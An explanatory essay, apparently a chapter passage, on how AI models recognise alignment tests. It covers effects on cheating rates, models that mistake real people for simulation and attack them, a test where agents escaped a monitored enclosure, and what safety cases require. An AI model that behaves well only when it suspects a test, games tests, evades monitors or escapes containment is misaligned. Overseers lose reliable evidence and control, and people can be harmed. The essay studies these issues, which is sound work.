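UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Suppose a team runs 500 such tests without a failure. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 0.6%. But at the same 96% rate, the agent would consider that it might be in a test in all but 20 runs. If only those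 20 resemble deployment, the limit is 14%. Even they may be unrepresentative, and an agent might recognise a test without writing it down.

This is a pessimistic calculation, because an agent can suspect a test and still behave normally. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour better or worse. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models also recognise tests, with rates rising from almost nothing to near American levels in a few months.

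#### Measuring the effect of recognition

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six AI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

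peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar on a task that tempts agents to cheat. One extra line told the agent that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, but the extra line also hinted at the purpose of the test. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

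Both experiments apply an idea from system identification. The agent's belief about the test is an input, and the only way to learn its effect is to vary it. A developer can run the same tasks with and without such a line and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as Fable 5.2's, the developer would need about 31 runs with the line and 31 without. Detecting a change as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400 of each.

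Making an agent believe that a test is real is much harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which four AI models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. UK AISI reports that its improved test environment no longer reliably revealed that it was a test. But when asked, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real use, because the tasks were unusual. A developer could make the tasks more ordinary, but they may then offer no opportunity for the dangerous behaviour.

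Comparisons with real use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, avoid this problem for situations that already occur. They can't supply data on a rare disaster. A gap measured on one AI model also may not apply to its successor. For example, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the same line.

#### Mistaking real people for part of a test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test after the July incident. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the agent reasons that nothing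 is real. This seems right, since an agent that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in deployment.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to deployment if it came from training, but it may not if it came from detecting the test.

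A developer can monitor deployed agents to catch what tests miss, but monitoring also has gaps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a UK AISI experiment in which agents tried to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest enclosure, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

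### What a safety case requires

Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI that rely mainly on finding nothing wrong when testing the finished system. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. It recommends that developers gather evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. An agent's ability to recognise tests strengthens this criticism, because a clean result may show only that the agent behaves well when it notices a test.

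Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight main claims, one of which is that the company's AI models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. According to its *System Card* (2026), by September the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cyber tests. It is encouraging that the incidents changed the assessment, though outsiders can't compare a word like "low" with a measured failure rate.

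The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live measurement, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This suits the acne app, because its early mistakes are likely to be minor and its physicians can intervene, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose first serious mistake could do irreversible harm. The operator would first have to restrict what such an agent can access, as Utah restricts what the app can prescribe, and then test whether the restrictions hold.
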